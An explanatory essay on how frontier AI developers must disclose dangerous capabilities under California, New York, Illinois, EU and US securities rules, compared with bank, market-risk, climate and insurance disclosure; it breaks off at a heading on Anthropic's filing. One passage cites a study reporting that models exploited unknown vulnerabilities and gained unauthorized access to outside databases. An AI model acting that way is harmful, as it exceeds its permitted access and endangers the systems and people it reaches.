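# Disclosing exposure to dangerous AI capabilities and defining the risk categories

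## What a risk disclosure contains and who must make one about AI

A risk disclosure is a company's statement to outsiders about what could go wrong in its business or with its products, how much harm that would do, and what protection is in place. Banks, insurers and listed companies have written such statements for decades, but the duty is new for developers, the companies that train AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It applies to "frontier" models, roughly the most capable ones. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with nearly the same definitions. The European Union has had its own rules for such models since August 2025, and developers that sell shares to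 the American public are also subject to federal securities statutes from the 1930s.

Suppose a developer with $4 billion in yearly revenue has just trained a new model, and its security team finds that the model can locate unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. The company's engineers already use the model in their work. The company wants to release it in two months and plans to sell shares to the public next year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice, reports that models have already exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The company in this example has to decide what to say about its finding, to whom, and by what date.

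### The five parts

A risk disclosure first needs a *risk category*, a named class of harm with a boundary clear enough for a reader to tell what falls inside. "Cyber risk" is too loose because it would include a model that explains how a firewall works. "The model enables a person without professional training to break into well-defended networks" is closer to usable. Small differences in wording can change what a category covers. The cyber clause in SB 53, for example, concerns attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs the model at every step seems to fall outside that clause, however much the model helped him.

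*Exposure* is how much harm is possible before counting safeguards. In a made-up example, 40 million people use the product, and one in a million of them, or 40 people, would try to break into a hospital's network. With the tools they can already get (the *baseline*), 2 of them succeed in a year; with the model, 10 would. The extra 8 break-ins are a crude measure of the model's *uplift*, and at $5 million of damage each, the exposure is $40 million a year. Every input is open to dispute. An average like this is also a poor measure of the risk of a rare single attack that kills dozens of people, which is the event the state laws are mainly about.

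*Safeguards* are the measures a company takes to keep a capability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse, screening requests with software, and checking the identity of customers who want advanced security work. If they stop nine would-be break-ins in ten, 0.8 a year still happen, and the *retained risk* (also called residual risk) is $4 million. This estimate is less reliable than it looks, because tests often measure how many *attempts* a safeguard blocks, and attackers try again. If a screen blocks 90 percent of attempts, someone who makes fifty independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, which is over 99 percent. The tenfold reduction in risk that the company reports would then apply only to attackers who give up after one try.

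*Incidents* are the events that the company must report once the model is in use. Suppose a customer uses the model to steal files from a supplier and nobody gets hurt. The company probably would not have to report this under the three state laws, because most of their incident types require a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The theft could still matter to an investor if the supplier sues or large customers leave.

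The laws require some of these parts more fully than others. SB 53, as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, requires a large developer to describe its capability thresholds, mitigations and handling of incidents, and to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It addresses retained risk only indirectly, by requiring the developer to review the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding on a release. No provision on the content of these descriptions and summaries requires a figure for exposure, so a developer could comply in words alone, without an estimate of the kind worked through above.

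### Harm to the company and harm to other people

People often confuse two purposes of disclosure. Securities disclosure is meant for people who buy a company's shares, while safety disclosure is meant for people who may never have heard of the company. The test for securities disclosure is *materiality*, which means whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. Safety disclosure uses the word "material" too, which adds to the confusion. SB 53 concerns "foreseeable and material" risks of mass casualties or very large property damage, but its list of definitions does not include "material".

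An event can matter to investors without counting as a catastrophe under the safety statutes. Suppose the developer's screening software fails its final tests, the company postpones the release by six months, and its value falls by $20 billion. Any investor would want to know about the failed tests, but nobody outside the company has been harmed, and the $20 billion loss does not count under the statutes. The amended New York law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, excludes lost equity value from damage to property, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315. Without that exclusion, a fall in share prices alone could exceed the laws' billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe.

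In the reverse case, the model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 hospital patients from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If the company expected to pay $1.2 billion in damages after such an attack, the added expected cost would be $240,000 a year, or 0.006 percent of its revenue. An accountant looking only at that figure would round it to zero, while a public-safety official would see that the chance of a mass-casualty event had tripled.

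An attack on that scale would also bring lawsuits, lost customers and new legislation, so the gravest dangers will usually matter to investors too. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, while harm to other people has no such limit, so a company that measures a danger by its own possible losses will tend to understate the largest ones. The same test result may belong in both a safety report and a share prospectus for different reasons, and filing one does not remove any duty to file the other. New York and Illinois both provide that their duties apply in addition to any imposed by other laws.

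### Who must file, what, and with whom

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, and their thresholds are identical. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The $4 billion company is a large frontier developer if its new model exceeds the compute threshold. A start-up with the same model and $50 million in revenue would have to provide a short report at release and report any critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework (a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks).

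| Regime | Who must file | What they file or publish | Who sees it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall only on those with revenue over $500 million | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report at each release; summaries of risk from internal use (large developers); incident reports | The public sees the framework and transparency report; the Office of Emergency Services receives the rest | January 1, 2026 |
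| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts (large developers) | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus an audit report (large developers) | The public; the state's emergency management agency; the Attorney General | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
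| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue threshold | Technical documentation and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models, also a notification and serious-incident reports; signatories of the code add a safety framework and a report on each model | Chiefly the European Commission's AI Office; firms that build on the model; the public for the training-data summary | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
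| US securities law | Companies that offer shares to the public or have listed shares; no compute threshold | Registration statement, annual and quarterly reports, and reports of certain events, including material risks | The Securities and Exchange Commission and the public | In force since 1933 and 1934 |

Older summaries of New York's law can mislead because they describe an earlier version. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, written while New York's bill still awaited the governor's signature, compares California's law with a version that applied to developers spending $100 million or more on computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it moved closer to California's. One remaining difference in wording matters for drafters. California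 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The "disclosure statement" that New York and Illinois require is more like a registration form, listing names, addresses, contacts and major owners but nothing about risk.

Illinois requires transparency reports from January 2027, when its law takes effect. The reports must summarize assessments made under the developer's framework, but developers aren't required to have a framework until a year later. This should make little difference to a company that already publishes one under SB 53.

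California's deadlines for the developer with the cyber finding are roughly as follows. Its framework should already be on its website. If the finding leads it to make a material change to that framework, such as rewriting the cyber threshold, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Because its engineers already use the model, the company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies. (In New York, the state office has to agree to a different schedule.) The summary may well be due before the public has heard of the model. The transparency report isn't due until the model's release, because lending the model to outside testers does not count as deploying it. The company may include the report in its system card, the longer document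 on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers publish with a model.

SB 53 lets the developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A list of the flaws the model found, for example, would help attackers. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Reports of incidents and of internal-use risk are exempt from public-records law. The public gets an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

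According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the EU AI Act requires developers to publish information on training data and copyright, while disclosures on matters such as risk mitigation go to EU and national authorities and to firms further down the supply chain. Californians can therefore read a summary of the cyber assessment that Europeans might see only if the developer chose to publish it or another law required it.

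California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the thresholds, but only the legislature can change them. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) argue in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that more efficient training could produce dangerous models below 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's models at the time fell below that threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than American rivals. The Institute for Law & AI says the proposed federal Great American AI Act would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties similar to those of California and New York. The act would not override the state laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

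### Why disclosure and not safety standards

California first tried a more prescriptive approach with SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and adopt safety protocols before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, then asked three academic and policy leaders for advice, which led to the California report. The report does not argue for or against any bill, but its reasoning points toward disclosure. Experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are, and there is not yet a rigorous science of evaluating models, so a legislature would have little basis for writing a technical standard. The report praises building codes, which specify the height of a stair to the half inch, but those numbers came from long trial and error. The people who know most about the dangers work for the developers, which had told the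 public little. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average transparency score was 47 percent on risks and 31 percent on mitigations. Publication would let officials see whether stronger rules are needed and where to aim them. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which regulating too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting too long leaves people unprotected. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence in the meantime.

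Some critics think that even this burdens developers too much. Another objection bears more directly on whether disclosure works: developers assess themselves. Each one chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and writes the summary, and since the law then holds it to its own framework, a vague framework is safer for the company than a precise one. The California report largely accepts this objection, warning that transparency is "often insufficient" without some way to verify what companies say. But California followed the report's case for trusting developers more fully than its case for checking them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which does little about vague ones, and the bill lost its requirement for independent audits during changes meant to satisfy opponents, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

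## How banks, insurers and listed companies define a risk and put a figure on it

Bank regulators require banks to record their losses, put them through a prescribed formula, and publish most of the inputs. Listed companies in the United States have a looser duty to estimate what they could lose when interest rates or currencies move, and an international standard applies a similar idea to climate. These rules were not written with AI in mind, but AI regulators now face the same problem the rule-makers did, which is that a company measuring its own risk usually wants the figure to be small.

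### Operational losses at banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital a bank must hold, and national regulators put them into force. Capital is, roughly, shareholders' money that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Part of it covers *operational risk*, which the committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* defines as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes fines and legal settlements but excludes losses from a bad strategy or a damaged reputation. So if hackers steal a bank's customer records, the refunds and lawyers' fees are operational losses, but the business lost when worried customers leave is not.

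The standard sorts these losses into seven types of event:

| Event type | Examples from the standard |
|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Unreported trades, embezzlement, bribes |
| External fraud | Theft, forgery, hacking damage |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Compensation disputes, injuries, discrimination |
| Clients, products and business practices | Breach of privacy, money laundering, product defects, model errors |
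| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism |
| Business disruption and system failures | Hardware, software and power failures |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Data-entry errors, missed deadlines, disputes with vendors |

A bank records a loss if it comes to at least €20,000, although national supervisors may raise the threshold to €100,000 for larger banks. The threshold applies to the whole event, not to each payment, and under the standard all losses with a common root cause count as one event. Suppose thieves break into a bank's systems and the bank has to refund 1,000 customers €500 each. The bank would record a single loss of €500,000. If it counted each refund separately, every one would fall below the threshold and none of the loss would be recorded.

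The bank also records when each event happened, when it discovered the event, and when it entered the loss in its accounts. These dates can be years apart. The bank assigns the loss to the year of the accounting entry, which for a lawsuit is the year it first sets money aside.

Ten years of these records go into the capital formula, which starts from the size of the business. The *business indicator* is built from three-year averages of items such as interest, fees and trading results, and it serves as a rough proxy for how much could go wrong. The bank takes 12 percent of the first €1 billion, 15 percent of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 percent of anything above that. For a bank with an indicator of €2 billion:

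(€1 billion × 12%) + (€1 billion × 15%) = €270 million

This is the business indicator component (BIC). The bank's own history then scales it up or down. Suppose the bank lost an average of €30 million a year over the past ten years. The standard multiplies that average by 15, which gives a loss component (LC) of €450 million, and compares the two components in the internal loss multiplier (ILM):

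ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC ÷ BIC)^0.8) = ln(1.718 + 1.667^0.8) ≈ 1.17

The bank must therefore hold €270 million × 1.17, or about €316 million. The multiplier is exactly 1 when the two components are equal, as the standard requires, because ln(e − 1 + 1) = 1. The requirement rises more slowly than losses do. If average losses doubled to €60 million, it would rise by only a quarter, to about €396 million. With no losses at all, the multiplier would be about 0.54, so the bank would still have to hold just over half of the €270 million.

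Banks with good records and low losses get a discount, which gives them a reason to keep their records properly. A bank of the same size that lost only €6 million a year would hold about €205 million. If its data failed to meet the standard, it would have to hold at least €270 million, its supervisor could demand more, and it would have to disclose publicly that its own loss data was not used in the calculation.

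A country may also set the multiplier to 1 for all its banks, which would leave the first bank with a requirement of €270 million however much it had lost. The *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association of financial firms that works on operational risk, lists Australia among the countries that leave loss history out and Canada among those that include it. Even where the multiplier is set to 1, every bank with an indicator above €1 billion must publish its losses for each of the ten years, net of recoveries. A bank whose supervisor has let it drop some losses as no longer relevant must show the figures with and without them and say how many it dropped. All banks also publish the items behind the business indicator, so an outsider can redo most of the calculation. Nothing in the state AI laws would let an outsider do the same with a developer's risk assessment.

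### Three ways to report the same market risk

American securities law leaves companies more choice. Since 1997 the SEC, the federal securities regulator, has required many listed companies to put figures on *market risk*, meaning what they could lose from changes in interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and the like. The rule is Item 305 of Regulation S-K, and the SEC's *Quantitative and qualitative disclosures about market risk* (2013) permits three forms of disclosure. An invented company, for example, owes $600 million at a floating interest rate, now 5 percent, with no repayments due until 2029.

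Its first option is a table that lists the debt by year of repayment, with enough of the terms for a reader to work out the cash flows:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Later | Total | Fair value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment due ($ million) | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Expected average interest rate | 4.9% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% | | | |

The second option, *sensitivity analysis*, is to report the loss that a hypothetical change in rates or prices would cause. The change should be reasonably possible within a year and at least 10 percent of the current level, unless the company has an economic justification for choosing differently. Ten percent of a 5 percent interest rate is half a percentage point, so the company would report a possible extra cost of $3 million a year.

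*Value at risk*, the third option, is the loss that the company doesn't expect to exceed over a given period, with a given likelihood, normally 95 percent or higher. The company might report that, with 95 percent confidence, rising rates will cost it no more than $9 million over the next year. In the other 5 percent of cases the cost might be $10 million or $40 million, and a reader can't tell which from the figure.

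One company may thus report $3 million and another $9 million for identical debts. *SEC Market Risk Disclosures*, an early study of the rule, warns that differences in format and assumptions may make the figures hard for analysts to use. The study also shows how to calculate the other two measures from the table, using the same assumptions for every company. The table is the most useful form for an outsider because it contains the fewest of the company's own judgments. An AI developer that published the raw results of its tests, with the number of attempts and the tools allowed, would similarly let readers apply their own assumptions.

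Some of the rule's less prominent requirements would also transfer well. A company must describe what its figures leave out and include the previous year's figures. If it changes its method and the effect is material, it must explain why and give both years' figures on a comparable basis. A company that uses value at risk may report how often its actual losses exceeded the stated amount. A one-day figure at 95 percent confidence should prove too low on about 12 or 13 of 250 trading days, so 40 such days would show that the company's model was wrong. But the company may instead publish the year's average, highest and lowest value-at-risk figures, which don't let readers judge whether the model was accurate.

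The SEC treats most of this information as forward-looking, which gives companies some protection from lawsuits if the figures turn out wrong. Companies must present it outside their financial statements, so the auditor's opinion does not cover it.

Fewer companies may soon have to report market risk. In May 2026 the SEC proposed, in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), to sort reporting companies into two main groups and extend most of the relief for small companies to every company outside the group for larger ones. The law firm Hunton, in *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, lists Item 305 market-risk reporting among the duties those companies would no longer have. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a company would need $2 billion of publicly held shares to join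 the group for larger companies, up from $700 million, and about 81 percent of reporting companies would fall below that line. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* notes that every newly listed company, whatever its size, would stay out of that group for five years. An AI developer could therefore list its shares at a trillion-dollar valuation and not have to give investors Item 305 figures for five years. A&O Shearman expects final rules on some of the SEC's proposals in early 2027.

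### Climate exposure without a forecast

A company can look up past movements in the dollar, but it has no comparable record of the climate in 2040 or of the carbon taxes that governments will have introduced by then. *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), from the International Sustainability Standards Board, therefore requires a company to report separately how much of its business is exposed to climate risk and how much it expects to lose.

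The company first labels each climate risk as *physical*, such as flooding, or *transition*, such as the cost of new limits on emissions. It must then disclose the amount and percentage of its assets or business activities vulnerable to each kind, as the IFRS Foundation's *Application of paragraph 29(a)–(c) of IFRS S2* sets out. The ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures Accompanying Guidance* (2023) gives the example of the number and value of mortgage loans in 100-year flood zones. A bank with €20 billion of mortgages, €1.5 billion of them in such zones, would report €1.5 billion and 7.5 percent.

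The €1.5 billion is the amount of lending at stake, not the loss the bank expects. A house in a 100-year zone has about a 1 percent chance of flooding in any year, or 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage, and most floods don't destroy the whole value of a house. A year later, a reader can see whether the amount at stake has grown. The weak point is that the reported percentage depends on how the bank defines "vulnerable". A bank that used a map of 200-year floods would report a larger share of the same loans, so the percentage means little unless the bank names its map. The IFRS Foundation paper responds to a question about how to apply this requirement.

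The ISSB excuses a company from estimating the financial effects of a climate risk if it can't separate them from other effects, or if the estimate would be too uncertain to be useful. It also excuses a company that lacks the skills or resources to estimate future effects. The company still has to explain why it gives no figure, describe the effects in words and name the lines in its accounts that they are likely to affect. It also has to give a figure for the combined effect of the climate risk and other factors, unless that figure wouldn't be useful either. As worded, this relief covers financial effects but not exposure figures, so a bank that can't estimate its flood losses still has to report how many of its mortgages are in the flood zone. Similarly, an AI developer may have no credible estimate of the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack, but it could report how many customers have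 access to its model's most advanced hacking features.

The United States, by contrast, is moving away from requiring climate disclosure. The SEC adopted its own climate rules in March 2024, suspended them when opponents sued, and proposed on May 29, 2026 to rescind them entirely, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026).

### What insurance leaves with the company

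An insurer limits its own exposure in the contract. The customer pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the next part up to a fixed amount of cover. Anything beyond that falls on the customer again. For a company with a $5 million deductible and $30 million of cover above it, the split looks like this:

| Loss | Company pays first | Insurer pays | Company pays the excess | Company retains | Share retained |
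|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $5 million | $15 million | $0 | $5 million | 25% |
| $50 million | $5 million | $30 million | $15 million | $20 million | 40% |
| $1 billion | $5 million | $30 million | $965 million | $970 million | 97% |

The policy does the most good for a loss of $35 million, of which the company retains only a seventh. At a billion dollars, the state AI laws' threshold for a catastrophe, this insurance hardly matters. A company could truthfully tell investors that it carries $30 million of cover and leave them with quite a wrong idea of its position. (Whether insurers will cover harm from AI at all is a separate problem.)

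The result also depends on how the contract defines an event. If a flaw in the company's software causes ten customers $5 million of damage each, that can count as one loss of $50 million or ten losses of $5 million. If it counts as one loss, the company retains $20 million. If it counts as ten, the deductible applies to each loss and the company retains all $50 million.

The Basel Committee lets a bank subtract an insurance payment from a recorded loss only after the insurer has paid. Until then, a $50 million loss stays recorded at $50 million, even if the bank is sure of its claim. By contrast, an AI developer reporting the risk that remains after its safeguards usually has to count protection that no determined attacker has tested yet.

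### How the figures went wrong

Value at risk can miss large losses if they are rare enough. Suppose a bank sells protection against mortgage defaults. It earns $1 million in 97 months out of 100 and loses $200 million in each of the other three. The chance of a loss in any month is only 3 percent, so the value at risk at 95 percent confidence is zero. Yet on average the bank loses about $5 million a month.

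Before 2008 some large banks held mortgage positions with a similar pattern of gains and losses, and they had fitted their models to several calm years. Their losses in the crisis far exceeded what the models had implied. Regulators responded by making banks also calculate value at risk for a past period of market stress. Later capital rules replaced value at risk with *expected shortfall*, the average result in the worst cases. For the trade above, the average over the worst 5 percent of months is a loss of about $120 million.

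A better measure doesn't help if the company can change the model when it dislikes the result. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase gave its chief investment office a new value-at-risk model, which roughly halved the office's reported risk. Traders there were building up positions in credit derivatives that later lost about $6 billion. The bank told investors about the new model only in May, when it went back to the old one and disclosed mounting losses.

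A less dramatic problem with sensitivity analysis is that companies easily get into the habit of testing only the minimum change. Some filings state that a 10 percent change in the value of the dollar would have no material effect on results, but an index of the dollar against other major currencies fell by nearly 11 percent in the first half of 2025. The minimum works even worse for interest rates when they are low. If the company with $600 million of debt paid 0.5 percent interest, a 10 percent change would be 0.05 percentage points and the reported risk would be $300,000 a year, although rates can easily rise by 0.5 or 1 percentage point.

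Banks used to have their own models for operational risk too, and two banks with similar businesses could arrive at very different amounts of capital. The Basel Committee removed those models from the standard in its 2017 revision and replaced them with a common formula, which can also give odd results. In one of the standard's worked examples, which uses a window of 2012 to 2021, an event costs a bank €1 million in 2010 and €300,000 in 2013, and the bank recovers €500,000 in 2015. The bank is €800,000 worse off, but the event isn't counted because the recovery is larger than the only loss inside the window.

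Banks also disagree about which type of event a loss belongs to. Suppose a bank's AI system gives customers bad advice and the bank has to compensate them. The standard lists "model errors" under clients, products and business practices, "model / system misoperation" under execution, and "software" under system failures. If an outsider had tampered with the system, external fraud could also apply. ORX's *Event Type Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* offers guidance on commonly debated areas, such as misconduct and losses involving third parties, and ORX added notes on vendor fraud and rogue trading after surveying its members. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) reports that the European Banking Authority kept the seven types in August 2025 but put 26 more detailed categories beneath them. About two decades after the seven types came into use, banks still needed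 help applying them. This suggests confusion more than cheating, since the capital formula adds up all seven types and a bank gains nothing by picking one over another.

The boundary with credit risk does affect capital. If a borrower lied on a loan application and never repaid, the bank may already have counted the loss in its credit-risk calculation. If so, it leaves the loss out of its operational record. For climate, the Basel Committee suggested that banks keep the existing event types and flag any loss that climate may have caused, which avoids a new boundary. A single storm can damage a building, cut the power to a data center and lead to a lawsuit, which are three different types of event. Flags could work for AI incidents too, since many of them will also be ordinary frauds or break-ins.

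### What the figures depend on, and what AI lacks

Quantified disclosure in finance, where it works, relies on a common unit, a closed list of what to count, a history of losses and an auditor. AI has parts of these, but very little history of losses.

Banks measure risks in money, so they can add losses from fraud to losses from floods. Some AI harms can be converted to money easily enough, and the state laws use deaths and dollars of damage as measures. But tests of dangerous capabilities produce neither figure. If a new model solves 70 percent of a set of hacking exercises and the last one solved 50 percent, nobody can tell from these scores how many more hospitals will be hacked. That depends on who attacks, how well the targets defend themselves and what the attackers could already do without the model.

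The three state laws name nearly the same routes to catastrophe, so a closed list of risks already partly exists. But each developer sets its own capability thresholds, so two companies can report under the same heading and mean different things. Keeping a list usable takes steady work even in a settled field such as bank regulation. For example, A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026) reports that the Basel Committee amended its standard in March 2026 to clarify the treatment of rental income from investment properties.

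Banks must have internal or external auditors review their loss data regularly. Of the three states, only Illinois will require audits of AI developers. A bank's auditor can compare a recorded loss with the payment, but an AI developer's auditor will have a harder job, because no similar record can confirm the claim that a model would give a terrorist little useful help.

The missing history is the hardest gap to fill. Even a long record is a poor guide to rare events. If a bank faces a disaster that happens once a century on average, its ten-year record has a 90 percent chance of containing none. If the €30 million average in the earlier example came from a single loss of €300 million, the capital requirement would fall from €316 million to €146 million once that loss dropped out of the ten-year window, even though the bank would be no safer.

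Banks learn from small losses because their records include losses from €20,000 up. Under the state AI laws, most of the smaller failures that could build a useful history go unreported. Lowering the reporting threshold would help, but the Basel Committee notes that past losses are most relevant when they are clearly linked to a bank's current activities and technology. A bank normally needs at least five years of good data before its loss history counts in the formula, and few AI models stay in use that long.

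## Telling investors about dangerous AI capabilities

No American securities rule mentions dangerous AI capabilities. A developer going public must decide which of its safety findings belong in the prospectus by applying general rules that the SEC and the courts developed with factories, drugs and mergers in mind. The main example so far is the registration statement that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made public on October 26, 2026.

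### What the rules require

The basic rule is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must put in their filings. It requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. The company must explain how each risk affects it specifically and put generic risks, which any company could face, at the end. If the discussion takes more than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of at most two pages near the front. Once its shares are listed, it must repeat the discussion every year and report material changes every quarter. Item 105 requires a description of each risk but not a probability, a dollar amount or an account of the safeguards.

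Disclosure therefore depends on what "material" means. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders had to be told before voting on a merger, the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information that shareholders have. The Court rejected a looser test that would have covered anything a shareholder *might* find important, because companies afraid of lawsuits would then bury their shareholders in trivia.

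*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was holding them. The Supreme Court said that whether such an event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, judged in light of everything the company does. A 10 percent chance of a takeover can be material because a takeover greatly affects shareholders, while a 60 percent chance of losing a small customer usually isn't.

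Evidence doesn't have to be statistically significant to be material to investors. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court let shareholders sue a company for not disclosing a handful of reports that users of its cold remedy had lost their sense of smell. The remedy brought in about 70 percent of the company's sales. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't dismiss a dangerous behavior as immaterial just because it appeared in 3 of 500 test runs.

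Two newer rules cover cybersecurity. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting important events between regular reports, requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The Attorney General can postpone the disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires an annual description of how the company manages cyber threats and how its board and executives oversee that work.

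These rules cover only some AI dangers, because they define an incident as an unauthorized event that endangers the company's *own* systems or the data on them. If thieves copy the trained model from the developer's servers, the developer may have to file. If the model breaks into a hospital chain's network, the hospital chain may have to file, but the developer apparently doesn't have to under Item 1.05 unless its own systems are also in danger. A listed company also has no general duty to announce material news as soon as it happens. It can wait until its next quarterly report unless another rule applies or its earlier statements have become misleading.

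Liability is strictest at the initial public offering (IPO). Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the new shares can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company was careless or meant to mislead anyone. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. In the years after the IPO, most shareholders have to sue under Rule 10b-5, which requires proof of intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that shareholders can't sue over pure silence under that rule's ban on misleading statements.

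The damages can be very large. Anthropic's offering consists of 825 million shares at $70 to $78. If buyers paid $74 and the shares fell to $50 after news of a danger that the company should have disclosed, the buyers could claim up to $24 a share, or $19.8 billion in total, less any part of the fall that had other causes. The statutory protection for forward-looking statements doesn't apply to IPOs, but courts tend to forgive a forecast that came with specific warnings. A company's lawyers therefore have much more reason to add warnings than to cut them.

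### Weighing a catastrophe

The test in *Basic* works tolerably well for mergers because there is evidence of how likely a merger is. The Court pointed to board resolutions, instructions to bankers and actual negotiations. For an AI catastrophe there is nothing comparable. The following figures are invented, for a developer worth $1 trillion:

| Event | Chance in a year | Loss to shareholders | Chance × loss |
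|---|---|---|---|
| Failed safety tests delay the main model by six months | 20% | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| The government halts training after an accident at any developer | 3% | $400 billion | $12 billion |
| An attack using the model kills thousands and bankrupts the developer (low estimate of the chance) | 1 in 100,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| The same attack (high estimate) | 1 in 50 | $1 trillion | $20 billion |

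On the low estimate, the attack costs shareholders an expected 0.001 percent of the company's value, and a lawyer could defend leaving it out. On the high estimate, it is the most important risk in the table. The estimates differ by a factor of 2,000, and there is no record of past attacks to show which is closer. People inside the same company can disagree this much. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reported that an Anthropic researcher had quit over the dangers of AI and that one of his colleagues put the odds of AI causing human extinction at more than 10 percent.

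The Court didn't say how large the product has to be, and probably couldn't have, since it meant the test to depend on the facts of each case. A judge or jury would also apply the test after the event, when it is hard to believe that 1 in 100,000 was a serious estimate of its chance.

Magnitude is also a problem, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The test therefore gives the same weight to an attack that bankrupts the developer and one that also destroys a city. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, remarks that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. A danger that makes every investment worthless gives nobody a reason to choose one over another, so on a very literal reading of *TSC* it might not be material. It's hard to imagine a court accepting that defense, especially because the same weaknesses that could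 lead to extinction could also lead to smaller disasters, which shareholders would survive and care about.

Pension funds and other investors who own shares across the market are also exposed to losses at other companies. A cyberattack that took 2 percent off a $60 trillion stock market would cost investors $1.2 trillion, more than the developer in the table is worth. But *Basic* measures magnitude against the business of the company making the disclosure, so most of that loss wouldn't count.

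A dangerous capability, then, is usually material because of the lawsuits, regulation and public anger that would follow an accident, quite possibly someone else's. These belong to the second row of the table rather than the last. Anthropic's warnings are mostly of this kind. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a passage in which the company says that a significant safety incident involving "any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation even if Anthropic's own models caused no harm.

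Until recently, lawyers could half-joke about warning investors of dangerous AI capabilities. *AI* (2026), a February post on the securities lawyers' blog TheCorporateCounsel.net, asked whether risk factors should warn of a judgment day like the one in the *Terminator* films. By November, Anthropic had told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Anthropic's filing

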